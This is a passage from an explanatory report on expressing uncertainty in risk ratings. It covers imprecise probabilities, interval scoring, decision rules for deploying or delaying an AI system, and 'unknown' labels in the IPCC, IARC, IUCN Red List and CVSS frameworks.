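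The idea that some probabilities have no exact value is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people cannot use practical judgement to assign a number to the probability of every argument.

For a severity scale, an assessor can give lower and upper probabilities for each level "or worse". The result is a simple probability box, which sets limits on a whole distribution:

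| Severity | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or worse | 60% | 100% |
| Level 3 or worse | 30% | 80% |
| Level 4 or worse | 5% | 40% |
| Level 5 | 0.1% | 20% |

If the levels again stand for harms of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the expected harm lies between about 87 and 2,242. Most of that gap comes from level 5. Lowering its upper probability from 20% to 2% would cut the higher figure to 622, so studying the worst outcomes would be especially useful.

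Ranges also help when people know how likely each part of a risk is but not how the parts are related. Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the same attacks defeat both, both fail 10% of the time, and if one always works when the other fails, they never fail together. An analyst who doesn't know how the failures are related can report 0% to 10%, whereas reporting 1% would assume independence without evidence.

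### Paté-Cornell's levels

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of treating uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002), a thesis on industrial safety, matches these levels to particular methods. The last column of the table below extends the comparison to risk ratings.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Closest format for a rating |
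|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | An entry on a list of risks |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | The top of the scale |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | An interval rating |
| 3 | A best estimate | A single rating |
| 4 | One distribution of losses | A full distribution or a probability box |
| 5 | Several distributions, with chance variation kept apart from lack of knowledge | A set of distributions, such as one for each expert |

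A single rating is one level above an interval rating, so an assessor who replaces a 3 with "1 to 5" moves down a level. The levels describe how much analysis someone has done, and a best estimate usually takes more analysis than an upper limit, but an assessor with no view who writes 3 has done no analysis.

Upper limits also have weaknesses. Abrahamsson notes that people can always imagine something worse than the supposed worst case. Ranking risks by their plausible upper limits can also give a different order from ranking them by their means. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has a higher upper limit than a 50% chance of losing 500, but its mean loss is 10, compared with 250.

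Probability boxes are on level 4 because they combine chance variation with lack of knowledge. More research can reduce the lack of knowledge but not the chance variation, such as that in the roll of a die.

Paté-Cornell warned that a thorough treatment of uncertainty can be complex and costly, and discussed when it is worth the effort. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same levels of treatment to AI and argues that high-stakes decisions call for the upper levels.

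### Grading a range

Some assessors will give very wide ranges to avoid being wrong, and others will give narrow ones to look knowledgeable. When the true value later becomes known, the interval score can discourage both. For a range from l to u and a true value x, the score is:

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l, + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u

Lower scores are better. The first term is the width of the range, and the others apply only when the true value falls outside it. The symbol α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to values outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the score rises by 10 for each unit the true value lies outside the range.

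Suppose three forecasters give 80% ranges for the number of serious AI incidents in a year:

| Range | Score if there are 40 incidents | Score if there are 50 | Score if there are 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 | 10 | 60 | 560 |
| 20 to 60 | 40 | 40 | 440 |
| 0 to 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The narrow range scores best if there are 40 incidents. If there are 50, it misses by 5 and scores 10 + 10 × 5 = 60, which is worse than the score for the range of 20 to 60. The widest range contains all three outcomes, but it is so wide that it scores worst unless the number of incidents is surprisingly high.

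The scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by giving their honest opinion. Raising the top of an 80% range by 1 always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but it cuts the penalty for missing by 10 if the true value lies above the new top. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of that. The best top is the value the forecaster thinks has a 10% chance of being too low, and the same reasoning applies to the bottom.

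Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 ranges, from a 10% range to a 98% range. A weighted version of the score combines the median and all the ranges. Epidemic researchers still use the basic score. For example, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) applies it to 80% ranges.

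The score works less well for severity ratings because it subtracts one value from another, which treats the steps between levels as equal. Scoring estimates of deaths or dollars avoids this problem, although the largest numbers will then dominate the average score.

An 80% range also leaves out the most extreme 10% at each end, where a catastrophe may lie. Bracher and colleagues compare the weighted score with the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In their example, one forecast is centred on 60 cases and a narrower one is centred on 80. When 190 cases occur, the narrower forecast gets the better weighted score because it was closer, but the wider one gets the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a higher probability. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be more suitable when a single badly wrong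 forecast would have severe consequences. An assessor who gave a catastrophe a probability of zero would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happened.

### How people use ranges in surveys

Ellerby and colleagues tested whether people can give useful ranges with little training. They asked 40 people, mostly from the University of Nottingham, to answer 63 questions by drawing an ellipse on a scale. A wider ellipse meant more uncertainty or variation. When people copied the life expectancies of pets from a chart, the widths of their ranges correlated with the correct widths at 0.89.

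In another task, people saw five rows of seven blue or yellow marbles, with some marbles hidden, and gave a range for the number of blue ones in each row. The centres of the ranges rose as if people assumed that half of the hidden marbles were blue. A survey that recorded only a single number would therefore have turned their ignorance into a middle answer. The widths of the ranges still showed that ignorance, because they grew as more marbles were hidden.

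But the ranges widened only about 78% as much as they would have if people had allowed for every possible number of blue marbles. Ellerby and colleagues take this as overconfidence, which many studies have found when people estimate unknown quantities. Some people may simply have left out unlikely cases, such as six hidden marbles all being blue.

People also gave wider ranges when they didn't understand a word. When rating how well adjectives described them, they gave the widest ranges for invented words such as "brendacious", narrower ones for rare words and the narrowest for common words. Ranges were less reliable for revealing an ambiguous question. When asked to increase a recycling rate of 10% "by 50%", some people took this to mean 15% and others 60%, and most seem to have chosen one meaning without noticing the other. An assessor who misreads a risk question could likewise give a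 narrow range around the wrong answer.

The width of a range is harder to interpret when the question has no correct answer. The University of Marburg's *New publication in Behavior Research Methods* (2024) summarises a study in which people described their personalities using a slider with two ends. Their widths were fairly consistent when they took the test again, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.73. But the widths for extraversion and conscientiousness had a correlation of at least 0.94, so someone who gave a wide range for one trait nearly always gave a wide range for the other, perhaps because of how they used the slider. If risk assessors have similar habits, a reader should compare each range with the same person's other ranges before concluding that a wide one shows unusual doubt about that question.

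Combining experts' ranges can again produce a misleading middle value. If one expert rates a risk "1 to 2" and another rates it "4 to 5", averaging the ends gives "2.5 to 3.5", a narrow range that neither expert supports. Taking the lowest and highest values gives "1 to 5", which preserves the spread but hides that neither expert's range included 3. In *The Interval Consensus Model*, Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025) propose a statistical method for pooling ranges and mention risk assessment as a possible use. Publishing the individual ranges would let readers see when experts disagree.

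### Deploy or delay?

Suppose a developer gains 20 by deploying a system but loses 1,000 if the system causes a particular harm. Delaying gains it 0. Assessors put the probability of harm, p, between 0.1% and 20%, and nobody can justify a more exact figure.

The expected value of deploying is 20 − 1,000p, which is zero when p is 2%. The developer should therefore deploy if p is below 2% and delay if it is above. The expected value of deploying is 19 when p is 0.1% and −180 when p is 20%.

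The range has more than one middle, so choosing the middle doesn't settle whether to deploy. The arithmetic midpoint, half the sum of the two ends, is about 10%, and a developer who uses it will delay. The geometric midpoint, the square root of their product, is about 1.4%, and a developer who uses it will deploy.

Other rules use the range itself:

- **Maximin expected value** compares the lowest expected value of each option and chooses the option for which it is highest.
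- **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi developed, allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set.
- **A Hurwicz weighting**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected values. The weight on the highest value expresses how optimistic the decision maker is.

| Method | Calculation | Choice |
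|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic midpoint | 20 − 100.5 = −80.5 | Delay |
| Geometric midpoint | 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 | Deploy |
| Maximin expected value | −180 for deploying, 0 for delaying | Delay |
| E-admissibility | Deploying is best below 2%, delaying is best above 2% | Either |
| Hurwicz, 50% weight on the best case | 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 180 = −80.5 | Delay |
| Hurwicz, 95% weight on the best case | 0.95 × 19 − 0.05 × 180 = 9.05 | Deploy |

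A developer who uses the Hurwicz rule will deploy only if they give the best case a weight above about 90.5%. That weight is very optimistic, and a developer might find it hard to defend publicly.

Maximin suits cases where the worst outcome would be irreversible and waiting is safe. But delay often does harm. If the system would help doctors find cancers earlier, the developer also needs a range for the harm of delaying. The choice also depends entirely on the upper end of the range, so an assessor can get the decision they want by writing 20% to stop a project or 1.9% to approve it.

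*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that rules like maximin guard against not knowing the probabilities, but not against the worst outcome once the probabilities are fixed. If the gain from deploying were 250 instead of 20, the lowest expected value would be 250 − 200 = 50, so the developer would deploy. There could still be a one-in-five chance of losing 1,000, for a net loss of 750. A developer who couldn't survive that loss would need a separate limit on it.

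E-admissibility leaves the choice open here, but it can still rule out bad options. Suppose the developer could also deploy without monitoring, which would raise the gain to 20.5 and the possible loss to 2,000. Deploying without monitoring would be better than deploying with it only if the probability of harm were below 0.05%. Since the range starts at 0.1%, the developer can reject the unmonitored version without knowing the exact probability.

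Unlike a single rating of "medium", the range also shows what a study would have to find to settle the choice between deployment and delay. Lowering the upper end from 20% to 5% would leave the break-even point inside the range. Lowering it to 1.9% would make deployment the best choice under every rule in the table, while raising the lower end to 2.1% would make delay the best choice.

### Ranges too wide to use

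The most practical objection is that assessors may give ranges so wide that nobody can act on them. A range of 0% to 100% is always correct because it excludes no probability, so it gives decision makers no information. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that the lack of a clear choice can paralyse decision makers and counts this against imprecise probabilities.

Supporters answer that if the evidence can't settle a question, a method that always gives an answer hides that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting incomparability "not a bug" but a feature. That is reasonable for describing what someone believes, but a developer must still deploy or delay. So the range needs a decision rule, and fixing the rule before anyone sees the range makes it harder to pick a rule for the answer it gives.

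A range of 0% to 100% has a further problem, called belief inertia. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a system is dangerous as if it is safe. Seeing that result would move someone from 50% to about 91% sure that the system is dangerous. But no test result can move someone who started at exactly 0% or 100%, and the range includes both, so it stays the same however much evidence of this kind arrives.

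A slightly narrower starting range avoids this. If the assessor starts with 1% to 99%, one such result raises the lower end to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. Walley accepted that evidence cannot narrow a range that starts from complete ignorance, but noted that starting close to it can give reasonable results. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that 0% to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief. On an assessment form, people should therefore give ends they would be willing to revise, and leave 0% and 100% for things that are impossible or certain.

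### Should probabilities be sharp?

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people with imprecise probabilities can pass up a guaranteed gain. In one version of the example, someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin you know nothing about. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both gives you $5 whichever way the coin lands.

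If your probability of heads runs from 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15. Someone who applies maximin to each bet separately will refuse both and miss the certain $5. Someone with an exact probability will never refuse both, because at least one of the bets always has a positive expected value. Elga concluded that no good rule for imprecise probabilities could require accepting at least one of the bets.

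Several philosophers showed that some rules can forbid people to refuse both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Chandler found that at least one version of the imprecise approach, but not every version, satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. Others argue that a rule may reasonably allow people to refuse both bets, and that the rules that forbid it have odd consequences in other cases.

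The objection is still a useful warning about making decisions one at a time. A funder might consider one research project that pays off only if AI progress is fast and another that pays off only if it is slow. If the funder judges each project separately by its worst case, it could reject both. If it judges them together, it can see that funding both means one will pay off whether progress is fast or slow.

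### When evidence widens a range

New evidence can turn an exact probability into a wide range, although it normally makes people more certain. This effect is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. He writes whichever is true, the statement or its opposite, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads.

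Before the toss, the probability of heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the statement facing up. This means it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads now equals the probability that the statement is true, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The same thing happens if the opposite of the statement faces up, so you know in advance that looking at the coin will leave you with the wider range.

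One reply is that the evidence does depend on something you don't know. If the people in a group each had an exact opinion about the statement, they would all give heads 50% before the toss and then disagree after it, without any of them making a mistake. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not just a quirk of imprecise probabilities. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines possible remedies, such as changing how people update their beliefs or ruling out the sets of probabilities that cause the problem.

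These replies make dilation easier to understand but don't remove its effect on decisions. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before looking, buying it has an expected gain of 10 cents, so you would buy it. After looking, the lowest expected value of buying it is a loss of 40 cents, so under maximin you would refuse it. You would therefore expect, before looking, to do better by not looking, even though the information is free. People with exact probabilities never expect to lose by getting free information before they decide.

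Dilation also shows that the width of a range doesn't reliably measure the amount of evidence. The 50% for the coin was exact because of the coin's symmetry, and it widened into a range after you learned something. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave you with a wide range despite plenty of evidence. Readers who want to know how good the evidence is need to ask separately.

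### Scoring a range of probabilities

A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected result only by reporting their exact opinion. Such scores exist for single probabilities, but mathematicians have proved that no single-number score is strictly proper for imprecise probabilities.

Simple ways of scoring ranges can encourage assessors to report ranges that are too wide or too narrow. Suppose an assessor reports 0.1% to 20%. If the score uses whichever probability in the range turns out to be best, anyone could get a perfect score by reporting 0% to 100% instead. If the score uses the worst probability, narrowing the range can never worsen the score, so assessors will tend to report a single figure.

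The interval score is consistent with this result because it applies to a different kind of range. A forecaster who gives an 80% range for the number of incidents can take both ends from one exact distribution, whereas an assessor who gives 0.1% to 20% for the probability of a single event declines to choose one distribution.

Some researchers have proposed weaker standards that an imprecise score can meet. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) adapts scoring to account for every distribution in the set. The lack of a strictly proper score is a serious disadvantage when forecasters answer hundreds of questions and regularly learn the outcomes. It matters less for AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to grade exact probabilities against either.

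### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian can represent weak evidence and still use exact probabilities, because a probability based on weak evidence changes more when new evidence arrives. For the two coins discussed earlier, suppose you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If you have seen no tosses, your probability of heads is 50%, and one head raises it to 67%. If you have already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, your probability is also 50%, but one more head raises it only to 50.5%.

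Bayesians can also put probabilities on probabilities. In the deployment example, suppose the developer spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 20%. The median is the geometric midpoint, about 1.4%, but the mean is about 3.8%. The mean determines the expected value, so the developer should delay. A developer who thinks there is a 95% chance that the probability is 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is 20% gets a mean of about 1.1% and should deploy. The Hurwicz rule with a 95% weight on the best case leads to the same choice because it averages the two extremes with the same weights.

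The Bayesian method therefore has a clear advantage. Both developers need weights to reach a decision, but the Bayesian's weights are claims about the world that other people can question and new evidence can change. The method also avoids belief inertia, dilation and Elga's problem. Abrahamsson considered the Bayesian approach the most promising basis for a safety standard, partly for its strong theory and partly because it lets analysts treat chance variation and lack of knowledge separately.

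Its weakness is that the weights may have no evidence behind them. Giving equal weight to every power of ten is a choice, and giving equal weight to every percentage point instead would raise the mean to about 10%. Averaging into a single probability also can't explain why many people prefer Ellsberg's urn with known contents. Maximin can, because a $100 bet on red is worth $50 on average with the known urn but could be worth nothing with the unknown one.

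When the weights have some support, the Bayesian method is better because it uses information that a bare range leaves out. When the weights have no support, an assessor can try several reasonable sets of them. If every set leads to the same decision, the assessor doesn't need to choose between them. If the decisions differ, the result is in practice a set of probabilities.

### Use in AI risk assessment and what it costs

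In 2025 and 2026, researchers assessing AI risks used distributions more often than imprecise probabilities. The Delphi study of 24 risks and the ransomware study both collected distributions from experts. Touzet and colleagues found that most published estimates still measure what models can do instead of how likely and severe the harm would be. They describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to use bands of odds for likelihood, because exact probabilities are hard to justify for new or rare events. An assessor places each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. The bands allow some imprecision, but their widths are fixed, so an assessor whose range covers four bands still has to choose one unless the form allows more.

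Machine learning research on sets of probabilities is growing, although much of it concerns how AI systems should handle their own uncertainty. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes such sets as one of the most general ways to represent imprecision, with many other methods as special cases. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), AI agents choose the action with the highest worst-case expected value over a set of possible models.

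*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) comes closer to risk assessment. It applies the mathematics of sets to regulation and treats a bet as acceptable if its expected gain is at least zero even in the worst case. The developer in the deployment example would fail this test because the lowest expected value is −180. The proposal is theoretical, and developers' published frameworks still mostly use capability thresholds and verbal ratings.

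Giving a range takes little extra effort. Participants in the study by Ellerby and colleagues usually finished in 30 to 40 minutes, including instructions, or roughly half a minute per question. On average, they rated the method 4.18 out of 5 for ease of use. But the questions were simple, and people tend to be more overconfident when they draw a range in one step than when they build it up through several questions.

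More informative formats require assessors to give more numbers. For 24 risks on a five-level scale, single ratings take 24 numbers and interval ratings take 48. Full distributions take 96, because the fifth probability follows from the other four, and probability boxes take 192. Each expert in the ransomware study gave about 200 numbers. Assessors asked for that many may choose them carelessly, and the resulting probability boxes would be no better than single ratings of 3 given without thought.

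Computing time also increases. Abrahamsson reports that interval analysis takes about four times as long as a single estimate, probability bounds take 400 to 10,000 times as long, and simulations that separate chance variation from lack of knowledge can take more than a billion times as long. Faster computers have made this less important, and Abrahamsson notes that setting up a model often takes much longer than running it.

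An organisation can limit the work by asking for interval ratings first. Assessors can then build distributions or probability boxes only for the risks whose ranges cross a limit, such as the 2% in the deployment example.

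## "Unknown" as a category, and confidence stated separately

An assessor with no view can write "unknown" instead of a rating, or give a rating with a separate confidence rating that shows how good the evidence for it is. Either option keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. But an "unknown" changes a decision only if a default rule, set in advance, covers what to do about a risk that nobody can rate. The classifications of carcinogens, threatened species and software flaws all have a label for missing knowledge, but some define more clearly than others what should follow from it.

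"Medium, low confidence" still means medium is the best guess, so it suits an assessor who has an estimate based on thin evidence. An assessor whose evidence doesn't favour any rating over another should write "unknown".

### How the climate panel separates likelihood from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. For example, "likely" means 66% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

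The guidance forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood or confidence level. A middle likelihood should therefore always mean that the evidence supports a chance of around half.

Authors also have to match the precision of a finding to what they know. If they know only whether something will rise or fall, they report that. With more knowledge they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, then a full distribution. An AI assessor who knows only that a new model makes cyberattacks easier could likewise report that without rating how much easier.

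Assigning a likelihood normally requires high or very high confidence. If applied strictly, this rule could leave out a possible catastrophe that scientists understand poorly. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore allow low-confidence findings in areas of major concern, and encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution even when they can't quantify them.

IPCC authors don't always keep the confidence and likelihood scales separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the panel's reports in 2018. The experts gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it was paired with medium rather than high confidence. Under the guidance, "likely" means 66% to 100% in both cases. In earlier interviews, some authors had described the two scales as interchangeable. *Confident,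 likely, or both* notes criticism that authors apply the system inconsistently.

"Medium confidence" is also a middle rating, so an author who can't judge the evidence may choose it for the same reasons people choose a 3. The survey let experts decline to give a confidence level, but only 4% did so when evidence and agreement were both medium, compared with 14% when evidence was robust but agreement was low.

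### Strength of knowledge

In 2009, the risk analysts Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed judging the evidence behind a risk estimate by whether the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the process well enough to model it accurately. Later researchers call the result "strength of knowledge". *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) reviews ways to show it on a chart. In one, a bubble's position shows the probability and expected harm, and its size shows how weak the evidence is.

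*Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) applied the idea to risk matrices. On such a matrix, an AI developer could mark phishing as "Medium, strong knowledge" and help with biological weapons as "Medium, weak knowledge".

Reducing the four conditions to one mark can create a new middle rating. If each condition is either met or not, there are 16 combinations. Under one published version of the criteria, knowledge is strong only if all four conditions are met and weak only if all four fail, so the other 14 combinations count as medium. In Flage and Aven's original wording, knowledge is weak if one or more conditions fail. Goerlandt and Reniers found that, under that wording, the same 14 combinations could be read as either medium or weak.

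Their solution is to give data, models, expert judgement and assumptions a colour each, with grey for any that the analyst didn't use. They also suggest rating the evidence for probability and for consequences separately, which takes eight marks for each risk instead of one. For instance, engineers can simulate the damage from a ship collision accurately while knowing little about how often collisions happen. An AI developer might know what thieves could do with a stolen model but not how likely a theft is, and a single "medium" would hide the difference.

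It is less clear whether such marks help people decide. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate about how well they work in reports that combine many kinds of risk. The marks also need a rule for acting on them, because they have no effect if an organisation treats "Medium, weak knowledge" exactly like "Medium, strong knowledge". An organisation could, for example, order a study of every weakly supported risk that would need new safeguards if it were one level higher.

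### "Not classifiable" as a cause of cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and other exposures into four groups: carcinogenic (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (Group 2A), possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) and "not classifiable" (Group 3). IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which contains the rules, states that the groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. It adds that Group 3 is not a finding of safety and often means that there are large gaps in research.

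The numbering makes this warning easy to miss, because Group 3 looks like the safe end of a list that starts with proven carcinogens.

For some substances, that reading is nearly correct. Group 3 covers every substance that doesn't fit another group, including some that cause cancer in animals through a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans. It also includes substances that researchers have studied well without finding any sign of carcinogenic activity. IARC may add a sentence saying so, but the substance stays in Group 3.

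In *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals*, Smith and Perfetti (2019) counted 499 entries in Group 3, nearly half of everything IARC had classified. They argue that about a quarter of these belong in a separate group for substances that are probably not carcinogenic. Such a group existed at the time, with caprolactam as its only member, but the 2019 rules don't include the group. If Smith and Perfetti are right, Group 3 has the same fault as a middle rating, because it combines about 125 substances with reassuring evidence and about 375 without it.

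IARC leaves regulation to governments, so putting a substance in Group 3 does not automatically trigger any action. One government could order more research on it and another could ignore it, and both responses would be consistent with the classification.

### Species with too little data

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates species by their risk of extinction. Its "Data Deficient" category is outside that scale, so readers can't mistake it for a low or middle rating. According to BirdLife's *Data Deficient Species*, the category applies when a species could plausibly belong in either the safest category, Least Concern, or the most threatened one, Critically Endangered. Assessors who are sure that a species is in trouble, but unsure how much, must still choose a level.

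IUCN (2012) also says that people should not treat Data Deficient species as if they were safe, and that it "may be appropriate" to give them the same attention as threatened ones. To limit use of the label, assessors must document why the data are inadequate. IUCN notes that assessors can often rate a poorly known species from other information, such as the loss of its habitat.

A species labeled Data Deficient can be in serious danger. The red-crested tree rat had that label in 2008. Nobody had proof that it still existed until one turned up at an ecolodge in northern Colombia in 2011, and after the sighting it was listed as Critically Endangered (Undark, 2016).

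In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened* (2022), Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues estimated how common such cases are. They trained a machine-learning program on 28,363 species with known ratings, using information such as where each species lives and the pressures on its habitat, and applied it to 7,699 Data Deficient species. It predicted that 56% of them were threatened, compared with 28% of the species that IUCN had been able to rate. Among Data Deficient amphibians, it predicted that 85% were threatened.

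The program may overestimate how many species are threatened, since it labelled about 18% too many as threatened in a test on species with known ratings. Borgelt and colleagues also checked it against 123 Data Deficient species that IUCN rated after they had trained it. The program was right about 94 of these, and 62 of the 123, about half, turned out to be threatened. These species may not be typical of Data Deficient species, since assessors had found enough information to rate them.

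*Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* predicted that 29% of Data Deficient reptiles were threatened, while the study by Borgelt and colleagues predicted 59%. Both figures are higher than the 21% for rated reptiles in the first study, so treating the unknown species as safe would be a mistake under either estimate.

Researchers often leave these species out anyway. Borgelt and colleagues found that studies of biodiversity loss generally ignore them, as does an index that governments use to track progress on conservation. Suppose that 15 of every 100 species are Data Deficient and 28% of the other 85 are threatened. The overall share of threatened species then depends on the default:

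| Treatment of Data Deficient species | Share of all species counted as threatened |
|---|---|
| Count none as threatened | 24% |
| Leave them out | 28% |
| Count 56% as threatened | 32% |
| Count all as threatened | 39% |

Leaving species whose extinction risk is unknown out of an average has the same effect as assuming they match it, as with a missing rating on a scorecard. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* uses the average share of species threatened, 40.7%, only as a minimum for the 909 amphibians in this category.

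Sometimes the default chosen for unknowns doesn't affect the result. *A global assessment of the drivers of threatened terrestrial species richness* repeated its analysis with none, half and all of the Data Deficient species counted as threatened, and the results did not differ substantially. Someone assessing AI risks can run the same kind of check by entering the lowest and then the highest rating for an unknown risk, and doesn't need to choose a default if both lead to the same decision.

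### How a software standard fills in missing answers

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws from 0 to 10. They can adjust the score for their own organisation, including for how much a data leak from the affected system would matter. A team that doesn't know how much a leak would matter can choose "Not Defined", which counts as "Medium" in version 3.1 (2019) and as "High" in version 4.0 (2023).

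The difference can be large. Suppose an attacker can use a flaw over the internet, without a password, to read all the data on a system but not to change or delete any. Under version 3.1, the flaw scores 5.7 (Medium) if secrecy matters little to the organisation, 7.5 (High) if it matters moderately and 9.3 (Critical) if it matters greatly. A team that answers "Not Defined" gets 7.5. If version 3.1 used the newer default, the same answer would give 9.3.

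If the missing answer is whether attackers already have a working way to exploit the flaw, both versions assume the worst. So in version 3.1, "Not Defined" means a middle value for one question and the worst value for another. Readers need the code published with each score to see which answers were missing.

### Three default rules

An organisation can respond to an unknown risk by assuming the worst, pausing to investigate, or going ahead while watching for harm. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a system is dangerous. If it is, releasing it without safeguards would cause $100 million of harm. Safeguards cost $10 million and prevent all of it. A study that would settle the question costs $5 million, including the cost of delay. Monitoring costs $1 million but reveals a dangerous system only after $40 million of harm, when the developer adds the safeguards.

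| Default rule | Average cost if the chance of danger is 5% | Average cost if it is 20% | Average cost if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst and add safeguards | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pause and investigate | $5.5 million | $7 million | $11 million |
| Proceed with monitoring | $3.5 million | $11 million | $31 million |

With these figures, monitoring is cheapest when the chance of danger is below 10%, a study is cheapest between 10% and 50%, and assuming the worst is cheapest above 50%. An assessor who has written "unknown" can't say which range applies, but they may know how large the harm could be and whether anyone could stop it in time. If a dangerous system would do $10 billion of harm before monitoring could detect it, monitoring would be cheapest only when the chance of danger was below 0.04%, and few assessors who had recorded the risk as "unknown"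 could claim to be confident that it was that low.

Assuming the worst is simple and needs no further evidence. *Why IUCN Should Replace "Data Deficient" Conservation Status* (2016) proposes it for the Red List, with "Assume Threatened" as the new label. If about half of the relabelled species are safe, conservationists would spend much of their extra effort on species that don't need it. The new label would also make it harder to see which species need a survey. Australia's rule of rounding uncertain AI ratings up has the same problem. When an AI risk is poorly understood, the developer may also not know which safeguards would work.

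Pausing to investigate keeps the unknown visible while researchers try to resolve it. But somebody has to pay for the study, and people who would have benefited from the system have to wait. The study may also fail to give an answer, since researchers can't cause a catastrophe to test for one. Without a deadline, the pause could become a permanent ban. Setting a deadline requires a second rule for what happens if the question is still open on that date.

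Proceeding with monitoring brings the benefits sooner and provides evidence from real use. But users and bystanders bear the harm that happens before anyone notices it. The rule also depends on the developer being able to stop. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one it has published for anyone to download.

### Does "don't know" invite laziness?

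An "unknown" option could give assessors an excuse not to think. Krosnick and colleagues made this argument about opinion surveys in 2002, using face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. They found that offering "don't know" reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, and concluded that it discouraged people from working out what they thought. Many survey organisations have since left the option out.

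Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice online with 4,810 Americans. Everyone said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a randomly chosen half could also answer "don't know". Among those with the option, 15% of answers were "don't know" or blank, rising to 38.5% for the estate tax, which few people understand. Those who still gave an opinion were surer of it than people without the option, as would be expected if the option had removed guesses.

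The effect on overall opinion was small, about one percentage point on average, and could have been due to chance. It was larger among people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they didn't have the option, but when they did, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. The forced answers had pulled the result towards 50%, as hidden don't-knows do on a rating scale. On three of the eight policies, however, the least informed people's answers didn't move in the predicted direction.

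These results don't fully refute Krosnick and colleagues. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that some better-informed people probably chose "don't know" to save effort, because the balance of opinion in that group hardly changed. Some people who don't know also give another answer even when offered the option, and in the British interviews it did little to reduce midpoint answers. The dispute is therefore mainly about who uses the option. It helps most where many people lack knowledge, as AI experts do when they rate risks outside their own field.

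In the experiment, people without a "don't know" option could skip any question, but they did so only 10 times in 19,240. Letting assessors leave a box blank is therefore a poor substitute for printing "unknown" on the form.

IUCN requires documentation, which makes the label harder to use as a shortcut. But if "unknown" requires a written explanation and "medium" doesn't, a hurried assessor will choose "medium", so the two answers need to take about the same amount of work.

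### When it pays not to find out

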